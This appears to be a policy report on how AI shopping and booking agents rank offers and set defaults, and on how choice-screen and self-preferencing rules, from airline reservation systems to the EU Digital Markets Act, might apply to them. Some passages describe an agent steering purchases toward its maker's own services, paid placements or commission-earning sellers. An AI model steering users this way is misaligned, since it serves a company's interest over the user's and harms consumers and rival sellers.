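# Rules for how AI shopping and booking agents rank options and set defaults

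## How an AI shopping agent arrives at what it shows or buys

An AI shopping agent is software that uses an AI model to find, compare, buy or book goods and services for a user. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini recommend products in answer to a question. Two newer agents, Meta's Muse (released in September 2026) and OpenAI's Dots, can also place the order once the user approves it. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2026), calls this agentic commerce in its *Avis n° 26-A-05* and defines it as the partial or complete automation of the path to a purchase.

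Shoppers on an ordinary website scroll through pages of offers, but an agent gives them a handful or just one, so the order in which it lists offers, and its pick when the user states no preference, can move sales from one seller to another. Competition regulators have dealt with something similar in search engines and phone software, mainly with two tools. A choice screen makes the user pick a provider from a list instead of relying on a preset default. A ban on self-preferencing prohibits a firm from ranking or treating its own products better than rivals' comparable ones. In the European Union, such rules bind gatekeepers, the firms that the European Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law that sets conduct rules in advance for very large digital platforms. Whether either tool suits a shopping agent depends a good deal on how the agent gets from a request to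 an offer and who can affect the result.

### One hotel room, from request to payment

Suppose a user in the United States asks for a hotel room in Chicago for two nights, at no more than $400 in total.

The agent's model first turns the user's sentence into a task with a city, two dates, one room and a price ceiling. The sentence leaves open, among other things, whether the $400 includes tax, whether a hostel would do, and which part of Chicago suits the user. The agent can ask, or it can fill the gaps from what it has stored about the user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse acts on details a person mentioned only once. The agent's maker has almost all the influence at this stage, because it trains the model, decides what the memory keeps and writes the instructions that accompany every request. These instructions can be too general to settle a question about tax. PPC Land's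 *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* reports that Muse's open with the line "Your purpose is to make your user's life better."

Next the agent gathers its option set, the offers it can reach and will consider. According to PPC Land, the entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukėnas inspected Muse's code and found that it uses two methods. It either browses the web, which is slow and fragile but works almost anywhere, or pulls products from the catalog of Shopify, a company whose software runs online stores. A Chicago hotel is unlikely to be in Shopify's catalog, so Muse would probably have to browse hotel and booking sites. Google has a more direct path because its Universal Commerce Protocol, a common format in which agents and sellers exchange offers and orders, now covers hotel bookings.

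More parties influence this step than any other. The maker chooses the sources. If the agent relies on a search engine, the search company's ranking determines which pages it finds. A booking marketplace can block the agent, and a hotel's chances of being found depend partly on how easily software can read its site. The Autorité cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of product pages in France would let an agent recommend a product reliably. That estimate deserves some caution because it comes from Mirakl, which published it while launching a product to fix the problem. A hotel missed at this step cannot be added later, however well it would have ranked.

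Filtering can introduce errors. A room at $190 a night costs $380 for two nights, and taxes and fees of more than about 5% push it over the ceiling. If one hotel lists its price before tax and another lists the full amount, a careless filter can keep the more expensive room and reject the cheaper one. The agent's maker writes the filter, but sellers and marketplaces supply the price and availability data it uses.

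Suppose nine rooms remain. The user didn't say whether a better location is worth an extra $30, so the order depends on how the agent's maker weighted location and price. In 2025, OpenAI described part of how it ranked merchants selling the same product. According to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025), the factors included availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was the primary seller, and whether it had enabled Instant Checkout. Merchants paid OpenAI for that feature, which let users buy inside ChatGPT. OpenAI has since withdrawn that version of it, but the list shows how a ranking can include a business arrangement alongside ordinary measures of a good offer.

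*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) notes that retailers already change their web pages to appear more often in AI recommendations. The more serious worry is steering, which means moving a user's purchase toward an option for a reason other than the user's interest. An agent whose maker also ran a booking site could rank that site's rooms above equal ones elsewhere without saying anything false. A commission or an advertising contract could also give a maker a motive to steer, though whether payment changes agents' answers has to be tested by experiment.

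The agent then writes its answer, perhaps three hotels with a sentence on each. An option's place in the order alone changes its chance of being picked, and this change is called the position effect. The maker also controls how many hotels appear and how warmly the text describes them, and an advertiser may have bought space beside the answer.

An AI assistant can rank products accurately and still leave some consumers worse off, because people judge a product partly by what it is shown beside. Guo and colleagues model a stylized market with three products, in which an assistant correctly picks the two best for each consumer, who then compares them and gives too much weight to whichever attribute stands out. Some consumers would have bought the top product if the only alternative were a poor one. When the assistant shows it next to a decent mid-range product, its extra cost looks large, so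 they switch and lose more in quality than they save in money. These consumers end up worse off than they were without AI, although consumers as a whole can gain.

Everything so far describes assistance, in which the agent proposes options and the user picks. Under delegation, the agent picks and the user at most approves the purchase. Many products do both. Guo and colleagues distinguish the two by who selects the product, which seems the most useful distinction.

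Payment comes last. Kaziukėnas found that Muse can type card details into the seller's web form, use Shopify's checkout, or use Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. The user can also decline all three and finish the purchase on the seller's own site. Stripe reports that more than 1 million businesses accept Link directly, and that for the rest it issues a single-use card limited to the approved purchase. OpenAI's equivalent for Dots is ChatGPT Wallet. Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Either the hotel or the marketplace can refuse an automated checkout.

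Approval protects users from purchases they never wanted. It is a weaker check on steering, because it comes after all the other steps and covers only one room, one price and one card. Muse keeps a log of its actions that users can check. Meta's designers chose to ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo. According to PPC Land, they reasoned that a prompt at every step would train people to approve everything. That seems right, but it means most of the steps that shape the result happen without a prompt.

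### Which agent, which sellers, which offer

Arguments about regulating these agents often run together three choices that different people make at different times.

A default is what happens if the user makes no choice, whether of an agent, a seller or a product. The default agent is usually the one that came with the phone or the software. The Autorité points to Gemini in Google's Android system, Copilot in Microsoft's office programs and Meta AI in WhatsApp. A choice screen addresses this default by asking the user to pick an agent.

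Which sellers the agent can reach is a separate question that depends on technical formats, contracts and permission. Neither a choice screen nor a ban on self-preferencing directly addresses it.

Finally, the agent chooses which offer to put first or buy. Position effects, steering and the ban on self-preferencing all concern this choice. So do defaults, because a user who delegates the booking gets the agent's top-ranked room just by tapping "Allow."

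Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. A user could pick an agent from a fair choice screen, and the agent could rank options without bias, but the user could still miss the cheapest room in Chicago because the booking site that lists it blocks the agent.

### Who can buy what in late 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes Claude, together held more than 84% of the worldwide market for AI agents of all kinds in May 2026, according to a Sensor Tower figure that the Autorité cites. The ability to buy through an agent varies by product and country. Muse is available only in the United States. Dots reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists the European Economic Area and the UK among the new regions. But the Wallet went only to eligible Plus and Pro users in the United States, as the Chinese news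 site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported in *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户，可盯账单降价并在授权后付款*. Google's agent can buy on a merchant's website at the customer's direction, and Google also offers a checkout inside Gemini and its search engine's AI Mode. Amazon's Buy for Me purchases from outside merchants on a customer's behalf. Shop Direct, the program behind it, includes more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants, and tens of millions of those products are eligible for Buy for Me, according to Guo and colleagues.

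The Autorité estimates that under 5% of visits to shopping sites in France come from AI agents, and that the share could reach nearly 25% by 2030. It published this forecast in July 2026, when no agent on the French market could complete a purchase. Agent traffic elsewhere is growing fast. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a security company that verifies AI shopping agents, recorded a 100-fold rise in agent traffic over 45 days after the release of Muse and a rival called Instinct. Agents remained a small fraction of total traffic.

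### How sellers join, and how some refuse

Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), introduced in January 2026 with Shopify, Walmart, Target and others, is one of two competing protocols for connecting agents with sellers. A seller's site lists its services and accepted payment methods in a standard file, which an agent can read without a special agreement on format. To get a "Buy" button on Google's own pages, according to Google, a merchant must also fill in an interest form, complete the technical work and mark each eligible product in Merchant Center, Google's tool for uploading product data. The merchant remains the legal seller. Google still limits this checkout to selected merchants, for products in the United States, Canada and Australia.

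OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. Merchants apply to take part, send OpenAI their catalog through regular data feeds and build the connections for orders and payment. The original aim was purchases inside ChatGPT, but in March 2026 OpenAI told Modern Retail (2026) that it would concentrate on product discovery and move Instant Checkout into retailers' apps within ChatGPT. Target, Best Buy, Sephora and several other chains have joined ACP for discovery, and Shopify's merchants are included by default, with no setup, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI launches visual product discovery in ChatGPT* (2026).

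An open protocol does not guarantee that every agent can reach every seller. In May 2026 Originality.ai scanned more than three million public websites and found UCP files on 26 of them. PPC Land also quotes Manil Uppal, who works on shopping tools for agents, as saying that an agent needs approval from Shopify and then from each merchant's own system, which in practice limits access to the largest operators. If Uppal is right, a small agent may reach far fewer sellers than a large one listed beside it on a choice screen.

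In the sharpest conflict so far over shopping agents, Amazon asked Meta in September 2026 to remove Amazon's site from Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and then blocked the agent, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Shopify instead opened its catalog to Muse. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami 2026) offers a commercial explanation: retailers like Amazon want to keep human visitors because they can sell visitors' attention to advertisers and pitch them extra purchases. This is compatible with Amazon's stated reasons. An agent typing card details into a form looks a lot like a malicious bot, but Amazon also runs its own agent that shops at other merchants' sites.

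Other retailers have settled in between. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. PYMNTS also reports that 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's website, so an agent without access to Amazon leaves out the site where most of these purchases are made.

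### Where the money comes from

Subscriptions are the most visible source of revenue. Most people can use Muse free, and paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. ChatGPT also has free and paid tiers. A subscription gives the maker no direct financial stake in which hotel the user books.

Commissions can give a company that runs a shopping agent an incentive to favor sales that earn it money. OpenAI earned money from merchants when ChatGPT users bought through its original Instant Checkout. A marketplace that runs its own agent has a related incentive. In Guo and colleagues' model, the platform earns a commission on products it hosts and nothing when its agent sends a sale elsewhere.

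AI companies differ on whether to show ads in their assistants. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the free tier and the Go plan. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, ended its own tests early in 2026 for fear of losing users' trust, and Anthropic has said it will keep Claude free of ads. In July the Autorité recorded no advertising in Gemini. Meta told The Next Web that Muse has no ads (*Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*), and it says it does not share Muse conversations with its ad systems. Those conversations are an unusually detailed record of what people intend to buy, and for now Meta is keeping them from the business that could earn the most from them. Its advertising revenue was $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land.

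## Choice screens and bans on self-preferencing in existing law

US regulators dealt with steering in the 1980s, when airlines owned the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights. European regulators later faced related problems in browsers, phones, search engines and online marketplaces. The resulting rules differ considerably in whom they bind and how much an authority must prove before they apply.

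### Airline reservation screens

In the mid-1970s, US airlines began extending their internal reservation systems to travel agencies. A plan for one shared system failed when United and American, the two largest domestic carriers, left to build their own, called Apollo and Sabre. The US Department of Transportation later described a market in which airlines or their affiliates owned every system and each travel agency did most of its work on just one. An airline had to appear in a system to reach the agencies that used it, so the systems' owners did not need to compete for airlines' business.

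Before 1984, airline-owned reservation systems listed their owners' flights first, and travel agents booked more passengers on those flights as a result, according to *Airline Computerized Reservation Systems*, a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Robert Crandall, then president of American Airlines, told Congress that the preferential display and the market share it brought were the reason for creating Sabre, American's system. Travel agents were the main route to passengers, and in 1987 they made 92% of their domestic airline sales through the systems, a figure GAO takes from the Department of Transportation.

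Accounts of the industry commonly say that travel agents made 70% to 90% of their bookings from the first screen and about half from its first line. Those figures overstate the effect of position, because a sensible list puts convenient flights near the top and agents would have booked many of them anyway. The Department still considered the effect real, explaining in the Federal Register (1997) that agents are more likely to book a flight in a better position, so a biased display wins bookings for its owner even when a competitor's flight suits the traveler better.

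The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the economic regulator of airlines, adopted display rules in August 1984. They applied to any reservation system that an airline owned and offered to travel agents, and the Board did not have to show that a particular screen had cost a competitor bookings. A system could not use an airline's identity, directly or indirectly, to order the flights in its main display. It had to apply its ordering criteria to all airlines alike and disclose them on request. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in 1985, and the Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, readopted them with some changes in 1992.

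Neutral ordering did not remove every advantage for the airline that hosted a reservation system. Several airlines and the two smallest system vendors believed that travel agents could get information and make bookings more easily and reliably for the host airline than for others. GAO called this "architectural bias". Muse has a close equivalent, because it can access Shopify's catalog more easily than ordinary websites.

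By 2003 US airlines had sold their stakes in the computer reservation systems, so the conflict of interest behind the rules had largely disappeared, and airlines were selling many tickets on their own websites. The rules were due to lapse in January 2004 unless the Department of Transportation extended them. In *Justice Department Files Comments in Airline Computer Reservations Systems Rulemaking* (2003), the US Department of Justice said conditions had changed enough to let the rules that had proved ineffective expire. The Department of Transportation ended most of the rules on January 31, 2004, and kept the ban on display bias only until the end of July. In 2016 it adopted a lighter rule that lets airlines and ticket agents favor a carrier in their flight listings if they disclose the bias.

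The EU adopted its own code of conduct in 1989 and replaced it in 2009 with Regulation 80/2009. This code binds every vendor of a computerized reservation system that sells air tickets in the EU, whether or not an airline owns it. Airlines that own a system have extra duties to keep them from withholding flight data from competing systems. The code requires a neutral main display that lists flights either by fare or with nonstop flights first, by departure time, followed by all other flights by total journey time. A traveler can ask for a different order. Any price used for ranking must include taxes and charges, which would have prevented the filtering error in the Chicago hotel search. The code was still in force in 2025, while the European Commission was preparing broader rules on online ticket sales that could replace it.

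### Choice screens before the Digital Markets Act

The best-known early choice screen came from a European Commission case against Microsoft, which dominated PC operating systems. The Commission objected that Microsoft tied its Internet Explorer browser to Windows. To end the case, Microsoft made a legally binding commitment in December 2009 to show a screen offering up to 12 browsers to Windows users in Europe whose default was Internet Explorer. The commitment lasted five years. The five most widely used browsers came first, in random order, and users could scroll sideways to the rest.

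Soon after the browser choice screen launched, Rob Weir, a programmer, found that Microsoft's code for shuffling the browsers put Internet Explorer last of the five about half the time, and Microsoft had to correct it. More seriously, the screen was missing from a version of Windows 7 between May 2011 and July 2012, and about 15 million users never saw it. Microsoft blamed a technical error. The Commission had relied on Microsoft's own reports to check compliance and took more than a year to discover that the screen was missing. In March 2013 it fined the company €561 million, its first fine for breaking a commitment of this kind.

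The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) summarizes three kinds of Google contract that the European Commission condemned in 2018. Phone makers had to preinstall Google Search and the Chrome browser to license Google's app store. To get the licenses, they also had to promise not to sell devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved. Google also shared advertising revenue with manufacturers and mobile networks that agreed not to preinstall a competing search engine on a set range of devices. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. In 2022 the General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected the part of the decision about revenue sharing and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice upheld the reduced fine on July 2, 2026.

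The 2026 judgment matters for agents mainly because the Court confirmed that users have a "status quo bias" in favor of preinstalled apps. It also confirmed that Google had not shown that users' preferences or the quality of its services alone explained their behavior. The case rested on Article 102 of the EU treaty, the general ban on abuse by dominant firms, under which the Commission has to prove both dominance and abuse.

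In its 2018 decision, the Commission ordered Google to stop the conduct but let it choose how. Google added a choice screen for search engines on new Android phones in Europe from March 2020. The screen had four places. Google took one and auctioned the other three separately in each country, and the four engines appeared in random order. A winner paid Google the amount of the fourth-highest bid each time a user selected it. This design favored search engines that earned the most from each user over those that people might have liked best. Ecosia, which spends its profits on planting trees, refused to bid at first, and DuckDuckGo, which markets itself on privacy, complained that the auction priced it out. After talks with the Commission, Google dropped the auction in September 2021. Places became free and the list grew to as many as 12 engines, with the five most popular in each country at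 the top in random order.

### What Article 6(3) of the DMA requires

The DMA replaced this case-by-case approach with standing duties. These apply to gatekeepers, and only for their core platform services, which include search engines, browsers, operating systems, marketplaces and virtual assistants. The law presumes that a firm is a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and if its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A firm can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a smaller service after an investigation.

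At the end of 2025, the law covered seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) and 23 of their services, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The Commission removed Meta's Marketplace from the list in April 2025 after its business users fell below 10,000. Apple's advertising and maps services met the thresholds, but in February 2026 the Commission decided that neither was an important gateway between businesses and users.

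Article 6(3) places three requirements on gatekeepers. A gatekeeper must let users easily uninstall apps from its operating system, except those essential to its functioning. It must let them easily change default settings that steer them to its own products. And when a user first opens the gatekeeper's designated search engine, browser or virtual assistant, it must show a choice screen listing the "main available service providers". The article would most obviously apply to AI agents through its coverage of virtual assistants, if any agent counts as one.

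The article does not define "main" or fix an order, so each gatekeeper proposes its own method and the Commission reviews it. On iPhones in the EU, Apple lists its own browser, Safari, with up to 11 others that users in the same country downloaded most in the previous year. It shuffles the order. Download figures are easy to check, but they favor browsers that are already popular.

The Commission has mostly enforced the article by negotiation. In March 2024 it opened a case against Apple over the browser choice screen, default settings and uninstalling apps. Apple made the choice screen easier to use, let users change other defaults, such as those for calls, messages and translation, and let them remove Safari and the App Store. The Commission closed the case in April 2025 without finding a breach. Google has since agreed to give the chosen browser's icon a prominent place on the home screen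 of new Pixel phones, and to let users switch search engines from the menu of default apps. The icon's placement matters because someone who picks a rival browser but can't find its icon may well go back to the old one.

### Britain, Japan and the United States

Other countries have similar laws that work somewhat differently. In their 2025 compendium, the G7 competition authorities list the British and Japanese acts, the DMA and a German law among the rules written for large digital platforms.

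Under the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) sets duties firm by firm. It first has to find that a firm has "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity, which requires entrenched market power, a strategically significant position and turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. It then writes conduct requirements for that firm. In October 2025 the CMA gave this status to Google in general search and to both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. In January 2026 it proposed requirements for Google on choice screens and on fair ranking in search.

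Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act is closer to the DMA but covers only smartphone operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines. The Japan Fair Trade Commission designates companies based on their number of users, and it designated Apple and Google in March 2025. Since December 2025, both have had to offer choice screens. Google also may not favor its own services in search results unless it has a justifiable reason, a defense the DMA does not allow.

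The United States has no comparable statute, but a court order now deals with some of the same issues. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. The Justice Department asked him to order choice screens and the sale of Chrome. Mehta refused both in September 2025. He rejected choice screens because he was reluctant to have a court design products and doubted that the screens would lead many users to switch search engines.

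Mehta's order applies only to Google and lasts six years. Google may still pay to be the default, but it may not sign exclusive distribution deals for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and default contracts can last at most a year. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Mehta included Gemini because AI chatbots had become the most likely challengers to Google's search engine, and Google could otherwise have shut them out with the same kinds of contract. The order therefore affects which AI assistant comes with a phone, but not which hotel the assistant recommends. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed in February.

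### Self-preferencing: Google Shopping and Amazon

The modern rules on self-preferencing started with a dispute over price comparison websites. *How to implement the self-preferencing ban*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, summarizes the European Commission's 2017 Google Shopping decision. The Commission found that Google placed its own comparison service at the top of its search results, in a box with pictures. Competing services appeared as plain links, and algorithms that Google did not apply to its own service pushed them down to the bottom of the first page or further. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, only on page four.

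The Commission objected that Google denied competitors the format of its product box and applied different algorithms to its own service and to theirs. It did not object to the box itself, and it accepted that richer product results could improve Google's search engine. It fined Google €2.42 billion and ordered equal treatment, again leaving the method to the company. Google then let competing comparison services bid for places in the box alongside its own service. By 2022 the Commission considered this compliant, but competitors disagreed.

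As in the Android case, the ban on abuse of dominance applied only because the Commission had shown that Google dominated general search and that its conduct could harm competition. The case lasted from 2010, when the Commission opened its investigation, until September 2024, when the Court of Justice delivered the final judgment.

In December 2022, Amazon avoided a European Commission ruling by making binding commitments about how it chooses the offer behind the main purchase button on a product page. Most buyers take that offer, which makes it a default in the sense used here. The Commission was concerned that Amazon favored its own retail business and sellers who used its delivery service. Amazon agreed to apply equal criteria to all sellers and to display a second offer whenever one differed enough from the first in price or delivery, with the same product information and purchasing experience.

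The second-offer duty lasts seven years and covers Amazon's marketplaces in the European Economic Area except Italy, whose competition authority had already imposed its own measures. This seems the easiest of the older remedies to apply to an agent, because it works on a single recommendation. An agent about to book a Chicago hotel could also show a cheaper alternative. Someone would still have to decide how different the alternative must be.

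### The DMA's ban and the Google Search decision

Article 6(5) of the DMA turned the reasoning of Google Shopping into a general rule. A gatekeeper may not treat its own services and products "more favourably, in ranking and related indexing and crawling" than similar ones from third parties, and it must apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to the ranking. Crawling is how a search engine discovers pages, and indexing is how it stores and organizes them, so the ban also covers the steps that determine which options can be ranked.

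Once designated, a gatekeeper must not favor its own services. The Commission doesn't have to show that favoring them helped the gatekeeper or hurt anyone, and Bruegel notes that the gatekeeper cannot defend the practice by showing that consumers gain. It can still rank its own service first on objective grounds. In Bruegel's example, Google may put its comparison service on top because it has the most traffic, but not because it belongs to Google. Large firms will often do well on such criteria.

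The law does not define "more favourably". Its recitals, which explain its purpose, refer to a better position or more prominence. They extend prominence to ratings, links, voice results and cases where the user receives only one result. A single result closely resembles a shopping agent's answer, but the ban applies only where the agent is part of a designated service.

The Commission reached its first decision on Article 6(5), against Google Search, on July 23, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), Google had to comply from March 7, 2024, and the Commission opened proceedings 18 days later. Google confirmed in its second compliance report, a year later, that it had changed nothing since. The Commission sent its preliminary findings in March 2025 and reached its decision 16 months later. The case moved much faster than Google Shopping, but the breach had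 still lasted 28 months by the time of the decision.

Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, describes how the Commission applied the article. The Commission had to show that Google offers a service separate from its search engine, that third parties offer similar services which also appear in the results, and that Google treats its own better. It found that nine services met these conditions. Six help people shop, book travel or find places: the units for products, flights, trains, lodging and local places, and Google Maps. The other three provide translation, sports results and games, including solitaire, which users can play on the results page.

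Much of the argument was about when a block of results becomes a separate service. For shopping and travel, the Commission treated a block as separate if users could filter and compare competing offers on the results page with a view to buying. It also looked at where the information came from. A search engine, as the law defines it, searches in principle all websites. Google fills its sports box mostly with data licensed from a particular group of suppliers, so the Commission treated the box as a separate service. Rijo points out that the same reasoning could apply to anything built mainly on licensed feeds. Shopping agents often rely on feeds that merchants supply.

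The fine was €460 million, about 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover, against a legal maximum of 10%. The order to change the results page probably matters more. The European Commission gave Google 60 days to comply, with periodic penalties of up to 5% of worldwide turnover if it did not (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). That announcement also covers a separate fine over Google's app store.

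Google rolled out a new layout on September 8. For a hotel search, one specialized search service such as Booking.com or Expedia now appears at the top, with two more below it in less detail. A row of individual hotels follows, without the real-time prices shown previously. Google's algorithm still decides the order. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA*, comparison services and direct suppliers such as hotels and airlines now have separate units for hotel, flight, transport and product searches.

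Google told Reuters that the changes were the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's history, and that tests with millions of European users had shown a high level of dissatisfaction (Foo, in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*). It also said that earlier changes under the DMA had cut free direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%. Google has just been penalized and has an obvious interest in making compliance look harmful, but its complaint about hotels has some merit. Equal treatment protects Booking.com because it competes with Google's lodging unit. A hotel that wants direct bookings isn't a "similar service", and it can lose prominence when intermediaries gain it. In July, when Google was still testing its changes, the Commission considered those for shopping, hotels and flights substantial progress toward compliance.

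Google has said it will appeal the fines, according to Outlook India's *The EU has fined Google €890 million*. The appeal it announced on September 29 concerns a different July order, which requires it to share search data with competitors and open Android to rival AI services (Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*). The self-preferencing decision does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google places among its search results. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to those summaries and to AI Mode, and in July the Commission was still discussing those proposals with Google.

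## Which AI agents the existing rules already cover

The Google Search decision concerned a service that the Commission had designated in 2023. The DMA's duties depend on designation, and most shopping agents have not been designated. The Commission can designate a service only if it fits one of ten categories in Article 2(2): online intermediation (such as marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video sharing, messaging, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. Adding a category requires new legislation.

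A service must also be large enough, which normally means reaching the DMA's user thresholds in each of the last three financial years. Many AI products have not existed that long. Some respondents to a 2025 consultation asked for a shorter period, according to a European Commission staff paper. The Commission's *DMA Review*, a page of questions and answers, confirms that the criteria will stay as they are.

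By spring 2026 firms above the thresholds had asked the Commission 15 times not to designate a service. It accepted seven requests outright, rejected three and investigated the other five. In November 2025 it also opened market investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which are below the thresholds. If a firm's position isn't yet entrenched but foreseeably will be, Article 17(4) allows a lighter designation. The duties available under that article don't include choice screens or the ban on self-preferencing, so the Commission couldn't use it to impose either on a young AI company.

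### Agents inside designated services

The European Commission asks whether an AI feature is an integral part of a designated service, and so already covered by the law, or a distinct service that would need its own designation. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which run inside Google Search, are the clearest candidates for the first category. Göhsl (2025) similarly argues in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI* that the definitions of the listed services do not depend on technology, so chatbots and AI-generated rankings built into those services count as part of them. On that reading, AI Mode may not rank Google's own lodging service above Booking.com just because Google owns it. The separate Gemini app can recommend the same hotels, but it is not among the 23 designated services.

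An agent built into a listed service can still count as a separate service. Göhsl considers it separate if a company has embedded it artificially and it serves a different purpose for the user. For example, users reached Facebook Marketplace through Facebook, but the Commission treated it as a separate service. A shopping agent that completes purchases inside a search engine might also qualify. If such an agent is part of Google Search, Google must order the offers in it without favoring its own. If it is a separate service, Google Search must not favor it over similar services from rivals, but the DMA would not govern the order of offers inside the agent until the Commission designated it too.

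Amazon's assistant Rufus works inside Amazon's store, and the European Commission has designated Amazon Marketplace. Rufus therefore looks like part of a covered service, which would bar Amazon from having it recommend Amazon's own-brand batteries over comparable ones because they are Amazon's. The Commission discussed this kind of favoring with Amazon in 2025, in relation to the marketplace in general. Buy for Me is harder to classify because it buys from outside merchants, which a marketplace does not do.

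An assistant inside Booking.com, another designated service, would also fall under the DMA, but the ban on self-preferencing would restrict it less because Booking.com does not own the hotels it lists. If it moves a hotel up because the hotel pays a higher commission, it is not obviously favoring its own product. The European Parliament's resolution *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) notes complaints in the travel sector about Booking.com's performance programs for hotels, whose criteria are not transparent. Paid placement of this kind falls mostly under disclosure rules.

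Assistants built into phones and computers, such as Gemini on Android, Siri on iPhones and Copilot on Windows, run on designated operating systems. Users must be able to change the defaults, and Article 6(7) requires the gatekeeper to give other developers access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. The Commission's July 2026 order to open Android to rival AI services is based on that article. The order covers 11 features, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. *Keeping the Gate*, a legal analysis from Wolters Kluwer, finds that the final order leaves Alphabet more control than the April draft did. Microsoft now lets users set the Copilot key on Windows keyboards to open another company's AI service.

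These duties affect which assistant a person uses and how well it works on the device, but not which hotel it recommends. Article 2(22) defines ranking as the prominence of goods and services offered through intermediation services, social networks, video-sharing platforms or virtual assistants, or the relevance that search engines give to their results. The definition leaves out operating systems, browsers and messaging services. So if Siri is merely part of iOS, Apple must open the iPhone to competing assistants, but the ban on self-preferencing does not apply to the order in which Siri lists hotels. It would apply if the Commission designated Siri as a virtual assistant. Muse would raise the same problem in the EU, because Meta offers it inside WhatsApp, a messaging service.

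### Standalone agents

OpenAI's Dots is not part of any designated service. Göhsl concludes that agents of this type, which shop on sellers' own websites, fit none of the categories he examines.

The most natural home would be online intermediation, the category for marketplaces. The DMA takes its definition from the EU's platform-to-business regulation of 2019, which sets three conditions, and a service has to meet all of them. Göhsl goes through them in order:

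1. The company must provide the service at a distance, by electronic means and at the user's request. An AI agent easily meets this condition.
2. The service must allow businesses to offer goods or services to consumers, with a view to starting direct transactions between them. Göhsl finds this debatable. The agent acts for the consumer, and the seller may do nothing at all. But a seller who keeps a website open, knowing that agents visit it, could be said to offer goods through them.
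3. The company must provide the service to those businesses under a contract with them. Here the argument fails, in Göhsl's view. A marketplace has contracts with its sellers as well as its buyers. An agent that visits a seller's site needs an agreement only with its user, and the seller's only contract is with the consumer.

So an agent could take over much of a marketplace's work and remain outside the category. Göhsl allows one exception, which now matters. An agent meets the contract condition if sellers have accepted its terms, as they had to for Perplexity's shopping service.

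Perplexity was the main example when Göhsl wrote. Since then, OpenAI has had merchants apply to join its commerce protocol, and Google has asked them to enroll before they get a "Buy" button. Both arrangements look like contracts with sellers. The definition of an intermediation service applies wherever the sale takes place, so a service that only helps people discover products can qualify. The Commission has already designated Google Shopping as an intermediation service. It is less clear whether the definition is met for merchants whom Shopify includes by default, since their contract may be with Shopify alone.

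One agent could therefore be an intermediation service when it buys a pair of shoes from an enrolled merchant, but not when it books a Chicago hotel room through the hotel's website. Göhsl points out that the agent's maker decides whether to use contracts and could avoid them to stay outside the DMA. But the agent would then have to rely on browsing, which is slow, breaks easily and can be blocked by sellers.

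#### Search engines

The strongest opposing argument now concerns search engines, which Göhsl mentions only in passing, as a comparison. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate EU law on illegal content and other risks of online services. The DSA and DMA definitions of a search engine both centre on users being able to search "in principle, all websites". In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) conclude that a gatekeeper designation for ChatGPT "no longer looks far-fetched", but add that the DMA's test is more demanding.

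ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the DMA's user threshold for a single year. It would also meet the business threshold, because Annex E of the DMA counts the businesses whose websites a search engine indexes. The three-year rule could still delay a designation unless the Commission opened a market investigation.

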